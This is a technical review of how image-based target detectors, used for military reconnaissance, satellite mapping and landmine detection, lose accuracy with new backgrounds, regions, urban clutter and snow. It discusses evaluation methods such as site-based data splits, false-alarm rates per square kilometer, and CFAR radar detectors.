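Training a network on images without the target takes one extra training run. If it scores well above chance, the background can be used to predict the class. However, a network trained on whole images may not use the background, and traces of the target may remain in the images without it. Belloni and colleagues point out that radar echoes can bounce between a vehicle and the ground and appear outside the vehicle's outline. At 15°, a shadow is also almost four times as long as the vehicle is tall, so its tip may extend beyond the blacked-out area. Such traces probably explain little of the ATRNet-STAR result, since they should have helped in the new scenes too. The position of a mask can also reveal the class. When Shaya showed a network only the mask, it scored 5.2%, about twice the rate for guessing.

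Masking parts of the test images shows what a trained model uses, but it also introduces a domain shift. Filling the masked area with noise or ordinary clutter instead of black may reduce that shift.

Pasting targets onto new backgrounds keeps the image more natural. Shaya reports that Geng and colleagues swapped the clutter in MSTAR test images and that accuracy fell to between 50 and 60%. Visible seams, missing shadows or, in thermal images, unrealistic contrast between vehicle and ground may cause part of such a drop. A model can also pass because the new backgrounds are too similar to the old ones. The same editing can produce training images, but the test then needs different backgrounds.

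Attribution maps color the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a scenario in which a classifier rates a whaling ship as suspiciously similar to a military vessel, and a map traces this to the ship's harpoon. The harpoon is part of the ship, so a map that highlights the object does not prove that the model uses a sensible feature. Maps made by hiding one small patch at a time can also miss a feature the model uses if another feature is enough for it to answer correctly.

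An evaluator who inspects only a network's errors can miss its use of the background. *PAHD* (2024) associates background use with wrong answers. It shows a radar image of a BTR70 that a network confidently mistook for another vehicle, the BMP2, with the influential pixels scattered over the background. But Belloni and colleagues' network used the background to identify the BTR70 correctly. Because checking every image by hand is slow, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tried software that groups test images by their surroundings and describes each group in words. The software sorted military images by surroundings, but the descriptions overlapped, and the researchers do not consider it ready to replace human inspection.

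Splitting the data by site and day, so that all images from one site or day go into either training or the test, comes closest to a real deployment. Belloni and colleagues did this with a second radar collection of scale models, recorded in a laboratory at three different times against different backgrounds. Their network scored 92%, compared with 98% on MSTAR. The turret positions and viewing angles had also changed, so the gap can't be attributed to the background alone. Some splits seem strict but keep the background largely the same. *YOLOatr* (2025) notes that representative studies of the DSIAC infrared videos train on near vehicles and test on distant ones, which tests performance on smaller targets but hardly on new terrain.

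Even splitting the data by site can miss a shortcut if the sites share the same kind of grass. An average score across sites can also hide poor performance at one of them. Alblas and colleagues ran one classifier on vehicles from three videos filmed in Ukraine, and it scored 81% and 88% on two of them but 45% on the third. If all the tanks were photographed at one site, holding that site back leaves no tanks to train on, and the only remedy is to photograph tanks somewhere else.

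New images should cover all the classes, because adding them for only some can create another shortcut. Shaya trained networks on vehicles seen from 15° and tested them at 60°, where they identified 22.4% correctly. When 30 of the 40 vehicle types also had training images at 60°, accuracy on the other ten fell to 9.0%, and the network assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the 30 types. It had apparently learned to associate the 60° view with those 30 types. Similarly, if a team adds snow images of tanks but not of trucks, the model could misclassify trucks in snow as tanks.

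## Change of region and terrain in satellite and aerial imagery

A model that works at a new site may still fail in a new country, where the soil, buildings and vehicles can all differ from those in its training images. In overhead imagery, the surroundings fill most of the picture. At half-meter resolution, a truck 8 meters long and 2.5 meters wide covers about 80 pixels, while an image tile of 512 by 512 pixels has more than 260,000. Experiments can isolate the effect of region better than Project Maven's use in the Philippines did, though many control fewer conditions than they appear to.

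### How a new region affects a model

A neural network turns an image into features, which are numbers that measure how strongly each part of the image matches patterns the network has learned. Early layers respond to colors and edges, and later layers to textures, shapes and whole objects. In a network trained to detect trucks, the final layer draws a boundary between the features of trucks and those of background. Images from a new region cause errors when the features of their trucks or ground fall on the wrong side of that boundary.

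Soil and vegetation change the earliest features a model extracts. A green truck has a sharp color edge all the way around it on red soil but may have almost none on grass. Even plants of the same species reflect light differently and grow at different times of year depending on elevation, climate and soil, as Brood, Dumeur and colleagues explain in *Spatial Generalization of Satellite Image Time Series Foundation Models* (2026).

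Buildings and roads matter more in a network's later layers. Tiled, flat concrete and corrugated metal roofs differ in shape and texture, so features that detected houses in one country may respond weakly in another. A model trained mostly on images of trucks on gray asphalt may give a lower score to a truck on a dirt track the same color as the fields.

The mix of vehicles in the training data affects the final layer, which learns how common each class is as well as what it looks like. In crop mapping, Brood and colleagues found that classifiers trained in Austria and tested in Denmark mistook winter barley for triticale, a cereal with more examples in the Austrian data. Classifiers trained in Denmark did not make this mistake. A model trained where pickups far outnumber army trucks would presumably be biased toward predicting pickups in the same way.

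Shadows depend on latitude. At noon on the equinox, an object of height h casts a shadow of length h × tan(latitude). A truck 3 meters high has a shadow of 0.8 meters at 15° north, roughly the latitude of Manila, and 3.6 meters at 50° north, roughly that of Kyiv. At half-meter resolution, the first shadow is less than 2 pixels long and the second is about 7. South of the tropics, noon shadows point south rather than north, but this change in direction matters less than the change in length because engineers often flip and rotate training images at random.

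### Average and worst region in the Functional Map of the World

An early benchmark for regional differences was the Functional Map of the World task in *WILDS*, the 2020 collection of natural domain shifts. A model classifies each satellite image by building or land use, with 62 categories such as airport and hospital. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 onward. The standard model classified 53% of all test images correctly, but only 32% of those from Africa, its worst region. Including some images from the test years in training raised accuracy in the worst region to about 49%, a gain of roughly 16 points.

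The task gives a good reason to report accuracy for the worst region alongside the average. However, it is a limited test of performance in unfamiliar regions, because every region appears in the training images, although few are from Africa. Accuracy was about equal across regions on new images from the training years, and the large gap appeared only on images from other years.

### A large loss in France and a small one in Greece

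*FOTBCD* (Moubane, 2026) trained the same network on three datasets of building change and tested each version on all three. The network compares two pictures of a place taken years apart and marks the pixels where a building has appeared or vanished. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true changes, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training images | Tested in France | Tested in Texas | Tested in Christchurch |
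|---|---|---|---|
| France, 25 departments | 81.8 | 29.8 | 69.7 |
| Texas, 20 areas | 30.0 | 73.7 | 54.3 |
| Christchurch, New Zealand, one city | 34.2 | 73.0 | 89.4 |

On French images, the models trained on data from Texas and Christchurch score about 50 points lower than the model trained on French data, though this gap can be fully closed. Moubane attributes the gap to the narrow geography of the two smaller datasets and argues that a model's ability to transfer depends on variety in its training data.

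The Texas column does not fit that explanation. A model trained only on Christchurch, New Zealand, did almost as well on the Texas images as the model trained in Texas, while the model trained on most kinds of French landscape scored 29.8. Resolution does not explain the gap either, because the Christchurch and French images are both 0.2 meters per pixel, finer than the 0.5 meters of the Texas images.

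Differences in labeling are a more likely cause. The French labels come from comparing editions of a national map database and include demolished buildings as well as new ones, while the Texas labels focus on construction. If a model trained on the French data correctly marked a demolished house in Texas, that could count as an error.

The French test images also come from three departments absent from the training images. The score of 81.8 is therefore a score on unfamiliar places, but with the same kind of camera and labels. This suggests that much of the 50 points comes from how the datasets were made. Moubane's company sells a larger version of the French dataset, which is a reason for some caution about the claim that geographic variety is the remedy.

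A classifier of illegal waste dumps lost much less. Gibellini, Fraternali and colleagues (2025), in *Illegal Waste Detection in Remote Sensing Images*, trained it on tiles from Lombardy in northern Italy, where green fields and forests surround the towns. They tested it on 241 tiles from Attica in Greece, a region of dry brown hills. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 89.2%, a loss of 5.8 points. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 4.2 points, from 92.5 to 88.3. (The study's text attaches these two losses to the wrong measures.)

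The share of missed dumps changed more than these scores did. The scores imply that the classifier missed 71 of 869 dumps in Lombardy (8%) and 21 of 119 in Greece (18%), so the share more than doubled, although the small Greek sample makes the exact figure uncertain. False alarms hardly changed, at 3.4% of the empty tiles in Lombardy and 4.1% in Greece.

Part of the contrast with the building-change results comes from how each study scores its models. A classifier that labelled every Greek tile "waste" would have an F1 score of 66, while a model that marked changed pixels at random would score close to zero. Converting the French results to F1 gives 90 for the local model and 46 for the Texas model, so most of the contrast remains.

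The Greek test also changed fewer conditions. Its tiles came from WorldView-3, which had supplied some of the training images. The rest of the training images came from Google Earth and survey aircraft, so the training set was varied. Heaps of waste probably look more alike across countries than houses do. People had picked out the Greek dumps by eye on Google Maps, so the sample probably contains few that are hard to see. Without a model trained on Greek images, no one can say how much of the loss local images would recover.

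### When the camera changes along with the place

Gong, Wei and colleagues (2024) collected 32 tests in *CrossEarth* in which a model labels every pixel as building, road, tree and so on. They list which tests change the spectral band or the platform as well as the region. Some of these tests show how easily the effect of a new camera can be mistaken for that of a new region.

Gong and colleagues ran two tests with aerial photographs of the German towns of Potsdam and Vaihingen. The Vaihingen pictures record near-infrared, red and green light, so plants appear bright red. MTP, a model pretrained on satellite and aerial images, scored 62.6 in Vaihingen after training on Potsdam pictures in the same three bands, but 31.1 after training on ordinary color pictures of Potsdam. Its score for trees fell from 70.8 to 7.5, while its score for buildings fell only from 84.5 to 64.8, as one would expect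 if the altered color of plants were the main problem. Without the first test, the loss from the different color bands could have been mistaken for an effect of geography.

Even the test with matching bands changes the resolution as well as the town, because the Potsdam photographs show details of 5 centimeters and the Vaihingen photographs show details of 9 centimeters. Moving between aerial and satellite images has a larger effect, which depends on the direction. DAFormer, a network designed for adaptation to new conditions, scored 7.1 at outlining buildings in satellite images after training on aerial ones, and 64.3 in aerial images after training on satellite ones. Both tests also change the region, so neither score measures the effect of region alone.

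### Do very large datasets and foundation models solve the problem?

If a model fails because its training images came from too few places, one remedy is to train on images from nearly everywhere. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LEVIRDet*, report the best results so far for this approach. They assembled 174,488 images from satellites, aircraft and online maps, with 2.56 million boxed objects, and trained one detector on them. They tested it on nine other benchmarks of aircraft, ships, vehicles and other objects without training it on any of them. Its average precision across the nine was 80.6, using each benchmark's own version of the score. The best rival design averaged 75.5, even though a separate copy was trained on each benchmark.

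The new dataset includes training images, but no test images, from three of the nine benchmarks. On the other six, the lead was still 4.7 points. Three detectors trained on one older dataset transferred less well, scoring between 2 and 52 on four tests where the new detector scored between 28 and 60.

Consistent labels are probably part of the reason, along with size. Annotators added or revised over 90% of the boxes so that every source followed the same rules, and Yang and colleagues consider scale alone insufficient. This fits the French results, where what looked like a regional effect may have come from inconsistent labels.

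The experiment does not show that region no longer matters. Yang and colleagues kept the test images out of training but did not split the data by location, so the same airport could appear in both sets in images from different providers. Their detector beat weaker designs that had been trained on a benchmark's own images, but they do not report how it would score with the same training, so local images might still help. On one ship dataset, the detector found only 47% of the ships at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

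Gong and colleagues rely more on pretraining. Their model, CrossEarth, builds on DINOv2, a foundation model pretrained on ordinary photographs. During training, a program restyles some images, changing the color and texture of random patches to resemble scenes from around the world. Restyling about one image in ten worked best. The model also learns to fill in masked parts of images. CrossEarth had the highest score on 26 of 32 tests.

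Some of those tests compare climate zones and include a model trained in each zone, so the recoverable part can be calculated. The table shows models trained on subtropical images and tested on temperate ones.

| Model | Subtropical, at home | Subtropical to temperate | Trained and tested in temperate | Drop | Recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv2 | 60.9 | 10.0 | 39.9 | 50.9 | 29.9 |
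| DAFormer | 68.0 | 36.0 | 45.0 | 32.0 | 9.0 |
| Rein (uses DINOv2) | 67.2 | 46.4 | 51.3 | 20.8 | 4.9 |
| CrossEarth (uses DINOv2) | 69.4 | 48.1 | 53.5 | 21.3 | 5.4 |

CrossEarth's score fell 21 points when it moved to the temperate zone, but temperate images were harder for every model, and training on them would have recovered only about 5 points. In the opposite direction, its score rose from 53.5 to 63.5, and training on images from the new zone would have added another 5.9 points. Unfamiliarity with the new zone therefore lowered the score by about the same amount in both directions.

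Newer networks have clearly reduced that loss. Most of the improvement seems to come from better designs and DINOv2, because the recoverable part of the loss is about the same for Rein, the simpler model on which CrossEarth builds. In this test, CrossEarth's additions raised scores as much within the training region as outside it. They helped more when the models were trained on Potsdam and tested on Vaihingen, where CrossEarth scored 67.5 and Rein 60.3.

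Pretraining on satellite images does not guarantee that a model will work well in a new region. ScaleMAE, which was pretrained this way, scored 35.5 on the same move between towns. Moubane's network, which also had a large component pretrained on satellite images, still lost about 50 points in France.

Brood and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that foundation models do not remove the problem. They tested models trained on many unlabeled images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, taken over a year or more to show plant growth. They left each model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top, using labels from one region. They then tested the classifier in other regions, using the same satellites and, for crops, a single European label scheme. This kept the camera and labels constant, which few other studies manage.

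Four crop classification models had a mean F1 score of 85 when trained in the test region and 60 when trained elsewhere. This 25-point loss is fully recoverable. It grew with the distance between the training and test regions, probably because crops grow at different times in different climates.

For tree species, the score fell from 78 to 43. Some of that drop comes from differences in labeling, because the French labels describe patches of a single species while the German and Polish labels name the main species of a stand. But even between Germany and Poland, where the labels are alike, scores fell by 7 to 28 points for every species that the models recognized reasonably well in the country they were trained on.

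Pretraining helped with trees, for which labels are scarce. The best existing foundation model scored 42 in new regions, against 32 for a network trained from scratch. With crops, for which labels are plentiful, the network trained from scratch did better, scoring 56 against 51. Brood and colleagues also cite *EarthShift*, a benchmark of single images on which foundation models for satellite imagery were no more robust to new regions than other networks.

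A model can use information about the region as a shortcut. When Brood and colleagues gave their model climate data as an extra input, its score on trees rose from 72 to 80 in its home region but fell from 41 to 37 elsewhere, presumably because it had learned which species go with which climate in the home region. Training the model to predict climate, soil and slope from the images instead raised its score elsewhere to 46, though this did not help in every direction of transfer between regions.

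These results disagree less than they seem to, because the studies used different methods and targets. Yang and colleagues trained a whole detector on carefully labeled objects from many places, while Brood and colleagues used labels from one region and did not let the models adjust. A tank's own appearance should also depend less on climate than that of wheat, which changes as it ripens. But the ground around a tank does change with climate, and a detector must avoid mistaking that ground for a target. Large, consistent training sets have made it much easier to find common objects such as aircraft and cars in unfamiliar places, but no one has shown that they make local images unnecessary.

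### Landmines on unfamiliar ground

In images taken close to the ground, a detector has to distinguish small targets from individual stones and blades of grass. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 detectors on two types of small surface landmine, using images of inert mines or replicas from a camera on a ground robot. The detectors were trained on images of grass and gravel in Italy, taken in sun, cloud and shade, and then tested on 4,436 images from the United States. All lost accuracy, but by very different amounts.

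| Detector | AP50 in Italy | AP50 in the US | Mines found in Italy | Mines found in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-DETR-Large | 88.0 | 79.9 | 80.5% | 67.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 86.5 | 74.6 | 78.5% | 57.5% |
| YOLOv12-Small | 90.8 | 47.0 | 84.7% | 39.7% |
| RT-DETR-XLarge | 78.8 | 18.7 | 70.2% | 18.4% |

YOLOv12-Small had the highest score in Italy, so a team choosing a detector by its Italian score would have picked one that misses 60% of the mines in America. Its precision also fell by half, from 92% to 46%, even though high precision should have been easier to reach in America, where about 81% of the images contain mines, compared with only 27% of the Italian test images.

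A labeling mistake initially made the loss look larger than it was. In the first release of the dataset, the American labels had the two types of mine swapped. Five YOLOv8 detectors trained on that release averaged 69 in Italy and 10 in America. When Lekhak and colleagues corrected the swapped classes and rescored the same detections, the American average rose to 35. They also redrew boxes and added missing mines throughout the dataset. Detectors trained and tested on the new labels averaged 88 in Italy and 43 in America, so a large loss remained.

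It cannot be attributed to soil and vegetation alone, because the American images also differ from the Italian ones in slope, camera angle, distance to the mines, and the size and color of the mines. In a plot of features from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, the Italian and American images formed largely separate groups, but the plot cannot show which of these differences separated them.

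No one trained a detector on the American images, so it is unknown how much of the drop in score such training would recover. RF-DETR-Large scored 79.9 on these images and YOLOv12-Small scored 47.0, though both had trained only on images of Italian ground. Most of the mines must therefore be visible, and at least 32.9 of YOLOv12-Small's missing points are not due to concealment.

RF-DETR-Large also uses DINOv2, further evidence that broad pretraining helps on new terrain. But Faster R-CNN, a much older design without DINOv2, came close, and the smaller version of RF-DETR scored only 60.0. The best detector is also about 18 times slower than YOLOv12-Small, which matters on a small robot. At the confidence threshold chosen on Italian images, it still missed about a third of the American mines. Lekhak and colleagues advise against relying on such detectors to declare ground safe.

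## Urban clutter and false alarms

A vehicle detector moved from open country to a city can still find most of its targets but be useless because it reports more false detections than anyone can check. Seen from above, civilian trucks, shipping containers and roof equipment can resemble military vehicles. In thermal images, hot engines and roof vents add bright spots. *One-Stage Cascade Refinement Networks for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2022), which introduced an infrared dataset with many urban scenes, lists cranes and street lights among the objects that resemble targets. Bouwmans and colleagues add that urban objects vary so much in shape and infrared response that the background has no uniform appearance.

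Buildings, bridges and street trees also hide parts of vehicles. A half-hidden truck usually gets a lower confidence score than a fully visible one, so real targets tend to score lower in cities, where lookalikes are more common. A threshold chosen on emptier scenes does not account for either change.

### A search of 400 square kilometers

Suppose a hypothetical detector produces 0.05 false alarms per square kilometer in open country and 1 per square kilometer in a city. Searching 400 square kilometers would then produce 20 false alarms in open country and 400 in the city. An analyst who spends half a minute on each would need 10 minutes for those in open country and over three hours for those in the city. If each area contains 50 military vehicles and the detector finds 45 of them, precision is 69% in open country and 10% in the city.

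Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the detector miss more vehicles. We can estimate how many by assuming that the vehicles' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, that the original threshold is 3.7, and that false alarms fall tenfold each time the threshold rises by 1.

| Threshold | Vehicles found, of 50 | False alarms, open country | False alarms, city |
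|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 45 | 20 | 400 |
| 4.0 | 42 | 10 | 200 |
| 4.7 | 31 | 2 | 40 |
| 5.0 | 25 | 1 | 20 |

Getting back to 20 false alarms in the city reduces the number of vehicles found from 45 to 25. The loss would be smaller if false alarms fell a hundredfold for each unit increase in the threshold, because a threshold of 4.35 would then be enough and the detector would find 37 vehicles. The loss would be larger if partial concealment lowered every vehicle's score by half a unit, because the detector would then find 39 vehicles at the original threshold and 15 at a threshold of 5.

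### Measuring clutter

A truck that is 8 gray levels brighter than the ground has a signal-to-clutter ratio of 4 if the ground's standard deviation is 2 levels, but only 1 if the standard deviation is 8. *Enhancing Evaluation Methods for Infrared Small-Target Detection in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) argues that the common version of this ratio misrepresents how detectable a target is, and uses the target's brightest pixel instead of an average. A target with one very bright pixel can cross a threshold even if its average brightness is low.

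The ratio describes a target in a scene, whereas a clutter metric describes the scene alone. Schmieder and Weathersby (1983), in *Detection Performance in Clutter with Variable Resolution*, divided an image into cells about the size of a target, measured the standard deviation σ of brightness within each cell, and averaged the results over the whole scene. The usual form of the metric takes a root mean square over the N cells:

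C = √[(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_N²) ÷ N].

In one experiment, people searched for military targets on a television monitor with unlimited time. When the signal-to-clutter ratio was low, they needed a resolution of about six line pairs across the target, or at least 12 pixels. When the ratio was high, they needed less than a quarter of a line pair. A camera that can find a truck in a field may therefore need to fly much lower, or carry a longer lens, to find the same truck in a town. Doll and Schmieder (1993), in *Observer false alarm effects on detection in clutter*, found that in moderate and high clutter the required resolution also depends strongly on how many false alarms observers make.

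The weakness of C is that it measures variation in brightness, not resemblance to a target. In a field of 1,000 cells, each with a standard deviation of 2, C is 2.0. A shipping container that raises one cell's standard deviation to 20 raises C only to 2.1, although it may well cause a false alarm. Deep furrows could raise C much more without producing anything that looks like a truck.

### Detectors that adjust to the local background

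Radar engineers have long used a detector that compares each point with its own surroundings, called a constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detector. Novak, Owirka and Netishen (1993), in *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, describe the version built at Lincoln Laboratory, a US defense research center run by MIT. For each test cell, the software takes a square ring of cells some distance away and computes their mean brightness μ and standard deviation σ. The gap between cell and ring keeps a target's own pixels out of the estimate. The software reports a possible target if

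(X − μ) ÷ σ > K,

where X is the brightness of the test cell and K is a constant. If background brightness follows a normal distribution, K = 3.5 lets through about 0.023% of background cells, whether the ground is bright or dark, smooth or rough.

High-resolution radar images of land rarely follow a normal distribution, so the false alarm rate does not stay constant. Walls and metal roofs produce extremely bright points, which are few but still far more common than they would be in a normal distribution. *Analysis of high-resolution land clutter*, a study with a fixed radar at Malvern in England, found that small areas containing such points caused most of the false alarms. A detector whose settings varied across the scene did better there than two standard versions.

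An uneven background can also hide targets. Suppose the ground has a mean brightness of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and a vehicle has a brightness of 20. The vehicle's score is (20 − 10) ÷ 1 = 10, well above the threshold of 3.5. If a second vehicle of the same brightness fills a tenth of the ring, the mean rises to 11 and the standard deviation to about 3.2. The score falls to 2.8, and the detector misses the first vehicle. Trucks parked in a row can hide one another this way, and a bright roof in the ring has the same effect. Weatherwax (2005) found in *An Improved Method for Detection of Stationary Targets* that the Lincoln Laboratory detector works very well if targets are far enough apart or the clutter is not too severe.

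### False alarms measured in a town

Few public studies of military target recognition report false alarms separately for each background. The clearest comparison, from the same laboratory, is *Effects of Polarization and Resolution on the Performance* (Novak, Halversen and colleagues, 1995). It tested a radar recognition system on 56 square kilometers of mixed ground around Stockbridge, New York, and then, with the thresholds and all other settings unchanged, on 18 square kilometers of houses, roads and railways at Ayer, Massachusetts. The system first ran a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector, then rejected objects of the wrong size, texture or contrast, and finally compared the rest with stored images of a tank and a howitzer.

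| False alarms per square kilometer | Stockbridge, mixed | Ayer, built-up | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the CFAR detector | 61.7 | 229.6 | 3.7 |
| After the size and texture checks | 12.7 | 56.6 | 4.5 |
| After comparison with stored vehicles | 0.11 | 0.17 | 1.6 |

The town had about four times as many early false alarms, but the final comparison removed nearly all of them. The last row counts six false alarms in Stockbridge and three in Ayer, so the difference may be chance. Three false alarms in 18 square kilometers are consistent with a true rate of 0.03 to 0.5 per square kilometer.

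This result shows that a detector can still work in a town if it has enough detail to tell a tank from a house. But the test conditions were favorable. The 136 target images came from Stockbridge, so no building hid a target and the study did not measure how many tanks the system would find in Ayer. The system also looked for a tank and a howitzer, which differ more from parked cars than an army truck does. And the images were unusually good, with a resolution of 30 centimeters and three combinations of transmitted and received polarization. With only one combination, final false alarms at Stockbridge rose from 6 to 229 at the same 90% probability of detection. With a resolution of 1 meter, the final comparison removed only a small share of the false alarms, so the results in Ayer would presumably have been much worse.

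Later results from the laboratory show how many detections are lost when false alarms are reduced. In *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997) tested a similar system on 1,528 vehicle images and 30 square kilometers of natural and built-up ground. It found 95% of the vehicles at 30 false alarms per square kilometer, 90% at about 1, and 80% at 0.1. Removing more than 99% of the false alarms lowered detection by 15 percentage points, far less than in the hypothetical city, because each stage used new information about an object instead of a higher threshold on the same score. The missed vehicles can be mainly hidden ones. In the 1993 study by Novak and colleagues, going from 30 to 0.3 false alarms per square kilometer lowered detection of camouflaged vehicles from 82% to 70% but lost no uncovered vehicles, although the engineers had set the thresholds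 on those same uncovered vehicles.

A detector can also use earlier images of the same place. *Wavelength-Resolution SAR Ground Scene Prediction Based on Image Stack* (2022) predicts what the ground should look like from a series of radar images and subtracts that prediction from a new image. The method found about 97% of the test vehicles with 22 false alarms in 144 square kilometers, or 0.15 per square kilometer. Ten of the 22 appear to be artifacts of the radar. Subtraction should also remove buildings in a city, but not civilian cars that have moved since the last image.

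### Moving a threshold to a new place

Recent experiments with neural networks, though not specifically in cities, show that a fixed threshold can transfer badly to new locations. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, trained a standard detector to find people in aerial photographs from mountain searches. They chose thresholds that gave 0.5 or 1 false alarm per image at one location and tested them, unchanged, at others. Across two runs and 15 test locations, the actual rates were 1.7 to 3.4 times the intended ones. In one run, moving from the looser threshold to the stricter one cut false alarms from 1.68 to 0.87 per image, but also cut recall from 53% to 45%.

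A second network that re-examined the 16 best candidates in each image raised recall by 8.8 points, with no clear change in false alarms. As in the radar systems, re-examining each candidate helped more than changing the threshold.

In *What Frame-Level Labels Can and Cannot Do for Small-UAV Point Detection*, Son, Choi and colleagues (2026) set a thermal drone detector's threshold so that it responded to about 5% of one set of empty frames. They point out that the false alarm rate may still differ in new scenes.

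In unfamiliar images, a detector may miss more objects rather than raise more false alarms. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector trained on one collection of street scenes and tested on another, where it erred mainly by missing objects. If a new environment lowers the scores of real objects more than it raises those of lookalikes, a detector with a fixed threshold will mostly make this kind of error. A city can have both effects, and only a test there will show which is larger.

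### Predicting difficulty from the image

An army planning a search would like to know how many false alarms to expect. In *Evaluation Testbed for ATD Performance Prediction (ETAPP)*, Ralph, Eaton and colleagues (2007) studied this problem for the US Army using 80 infrared images. They measured clutter, edges and target contrast in each image, ran a trained detector, and used regression to relate these measures to the detector's results. The measures explained 29% of the variation in false alarms per image. Adding the difference between each image's measures and the training-image averages raised this to 72%.

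The improvement suggests that false alarms depend on how unfamiliar a scene is as well as on how cluttered it is. If so, training on local images should remove some of a city's false alarms. Both percentages are probably too high, because the researchers selected the best predictors from a long list and seem to have measured the fit on the same 80 images. The corresponding model for a second detector, which was based on hand-written rules, explained only 50%. The two detectors had similar overall error rates but failed on different images, and Ralph and colleagues doubt that one formula can work for every detector.

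Huang and Zhang (2026), in *A Scene Detection Complexity Metric for Infrared Small Target Detection*, combined six measures into one difficulty score between 0 and 1. They ran seven detectors on 100 infrared images and counted, for each image, how many found the target without any false alarm. This count had a correlation of −0.90 with the difficulty score and 0.75 with the signal-to-clutter ratio alone. In one example, a cloudless sky scored 0.12 and all seven detectors succeeded. In another, a dense urban area scored 0.91 and four succeeded.

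Huang and Zhang chose one setting of the formula to maximize its agreement with the performance of seven detectors, which may account for some of the strong correlation. Several of the six measures also require knowing where the target is, so the score can explain why a detector failed on a labeled image but cannot predict how many false alarms a city without any targets will produce.

### Why average precision can hide the problem

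Researchers often build test sets from images that contain targets, which leaves little empty ground where a detector could raise false alarms. Suppose a benchmark shows the 50 vehicles from the hypothetical search in close-up images that cover only 4 square kilometers. At the original threshold, the detector would produce 4 false alarms in the city and on average 0.2 in open country. Average precision, computed only from boxes above that threshold, would be about 89 in the city and 90 in open country, compared with about 50 and 85 over the full 400 square kilometers. The close-up benchmark would therefore almost completely hide the twentyfold difference in false alarm rate between the city and open country.

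Pooling can also hide the problem, because a few urban images have little effect on an average taken mostly over fields. Measures that consider only images with a target hide it even more. Son and colleagues tested a simple method that compares each frame with the preceding eight. Its strongest response was close to the drone in 55% of the frames that contained one. But it detected only 0.6% of the drones when a single threshold for all frames was set to allow one false alarm in every two frames.

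It is better to plot detection probability against false alarms per square kilometer, with one curve for each background. The horizontal axis should be logarithmic, because false alarm rates can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. In the hypothetical search, the city curve reaches 90% detection at 1 false alarm per square kilometer, while the other curve reaches it at 0.05. At 0.05, the city curve is 40 points lower. Marking the operating threshold on each curve also shows whether a new threshold would help. If the curves coincide but the marks do not, the engineer only needs to adjust the threshold. If the city curve is lower, as it is here, restoring performance takes better training data, a sharper image or another source of information.

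## Season, snow and foliage

Drone photographs of the same field taken in July and January differ in most of their pixels. By January, stubble or snow has replaced the crops, the trees have lost their leaves, and the sun stays low. Each of these changes affects a detector differently, and some make vehicles easier to find.

Fresh snow reflects around 80% of visible light, and grass perhaps 10 to 20%. A dark green truck therefore has little contrast with grass and a great deal with snow, until snow settles on its roof and hood and hides its outline from above. A new fall also covers roads and old wheel tracks, which are useful clues to where vehicles are. White ground next to dark trees is hard on the camera as well. If the automatic exposure adjusts to the snow, a truck at the forest's edge may come out almost black. If it adjusts to the trees, the snow becomes a white area without detail.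 (Falling snow is a separate problem, because it comes between the camera and the target.)

Shadows are longer in winter. At noon at 50° north, a truck 3 meters high casts a shadow of 1.5 meters at the summer solstice and 10 meters at the winter solstice. On smooth snow that long shadow may be easier to spot than the truck, but trunks and branches also cast long shadows, which cover the ground with dark stripes. Leaves hide parts of a vehicle and surround it with fine texture. Bare branches hide much less, but they still cross its outline.

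### A year in one forest

The clearest measurements of how snow removes visual texture from a scene come from robot navigation. For *One year in a forest* (2026), Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues drove a half-tonne robot along six routes in a boreal forest in Quebec over 12 months. One program they tested estimates the robot's motion by tracking corners and other small high-contrast points from one image to the next. The share of these points in the lower half of the image, where the ground is, fell from 56% in summer to 1.8% in winter. For a second program, which chooses its points differently, the share fell from 74.5% to 0.8%. The second program's typical error in the distance traveled was 1.3 to 1.9% in summer and 1.9 to 7.4% in winter. The best method based on a laser scanner kept its median error below 0.6% in summer, autumn and winter, so the shape of the forest was still measurable when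 the cameras could no longer pick up the texture of the ground.

Plowed roads, rough snowbanks and the tracks of earlier vehicles all restored points. The loss was also much smaller in a rear-facing camera, which had the robot's own tracks in view. Snow could help a vehicle detector, since smooth snow contains few objects that resemble vehicles and fresh tracks may lead straight to a truck. But a detector could also learn to rely on tracks in the background, and it might then miss a parked truck after new snow covers the tracks. Boxan and colleagues did not test a vehicle detector, so both effects are plausible but were not measured.

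Summer was also difficult because sunlit patches among deep shade under the trees produced a wide range of brightness. On the coldest day of the trial, one camera's automatic exposure failed and every image came out too bright, a problem that winter training images would not fix.

### Roads and cars under snow

Training can sometimes recover lost accuracy even when snow hides the object completely, provided the surroundings show where it must be. *SnowyLane* (Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues, 2025) tested programs that locate lane markings on simulated German country roads with different amounts of snow. One program, SCNN, was 92% accurate on clear summer roads. A version apparently trained only on summer images scored 56% in light snow, which left the markings visible, and 4% when snow covered the whole road. Training on snow images raised these scores to 92% and 75%.

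Under full cover, the retrained program cannot see the markings and has to infer their position from snowbanks, roadside posts and the edge of the forest. This works because a road continues predictably under the snow. The position of a parked truck is not predictable, so retraining would probably recover much less when thick snow covers the truck. The three programs also differed before any training on snow. UFLD, another design, fell only from 82% to 62% under full cover, and training on snow images raised it only to 64%.

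The main public source of data on real vehicles in snow is still *Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)* (Mokayed, Sozos and colleagues, 2023), a set of 22 drone videos from northern Sweden. Nearly all of them show snow on the ground, up to 15 centimeters deep. The drone flew at 120 to 250 meters, and in the coarsest footage a 4.5-meter car is only about 20 pixels long. The best of three detectors then in common use reached an AP50 of 56.0 and found 48% of the cars.

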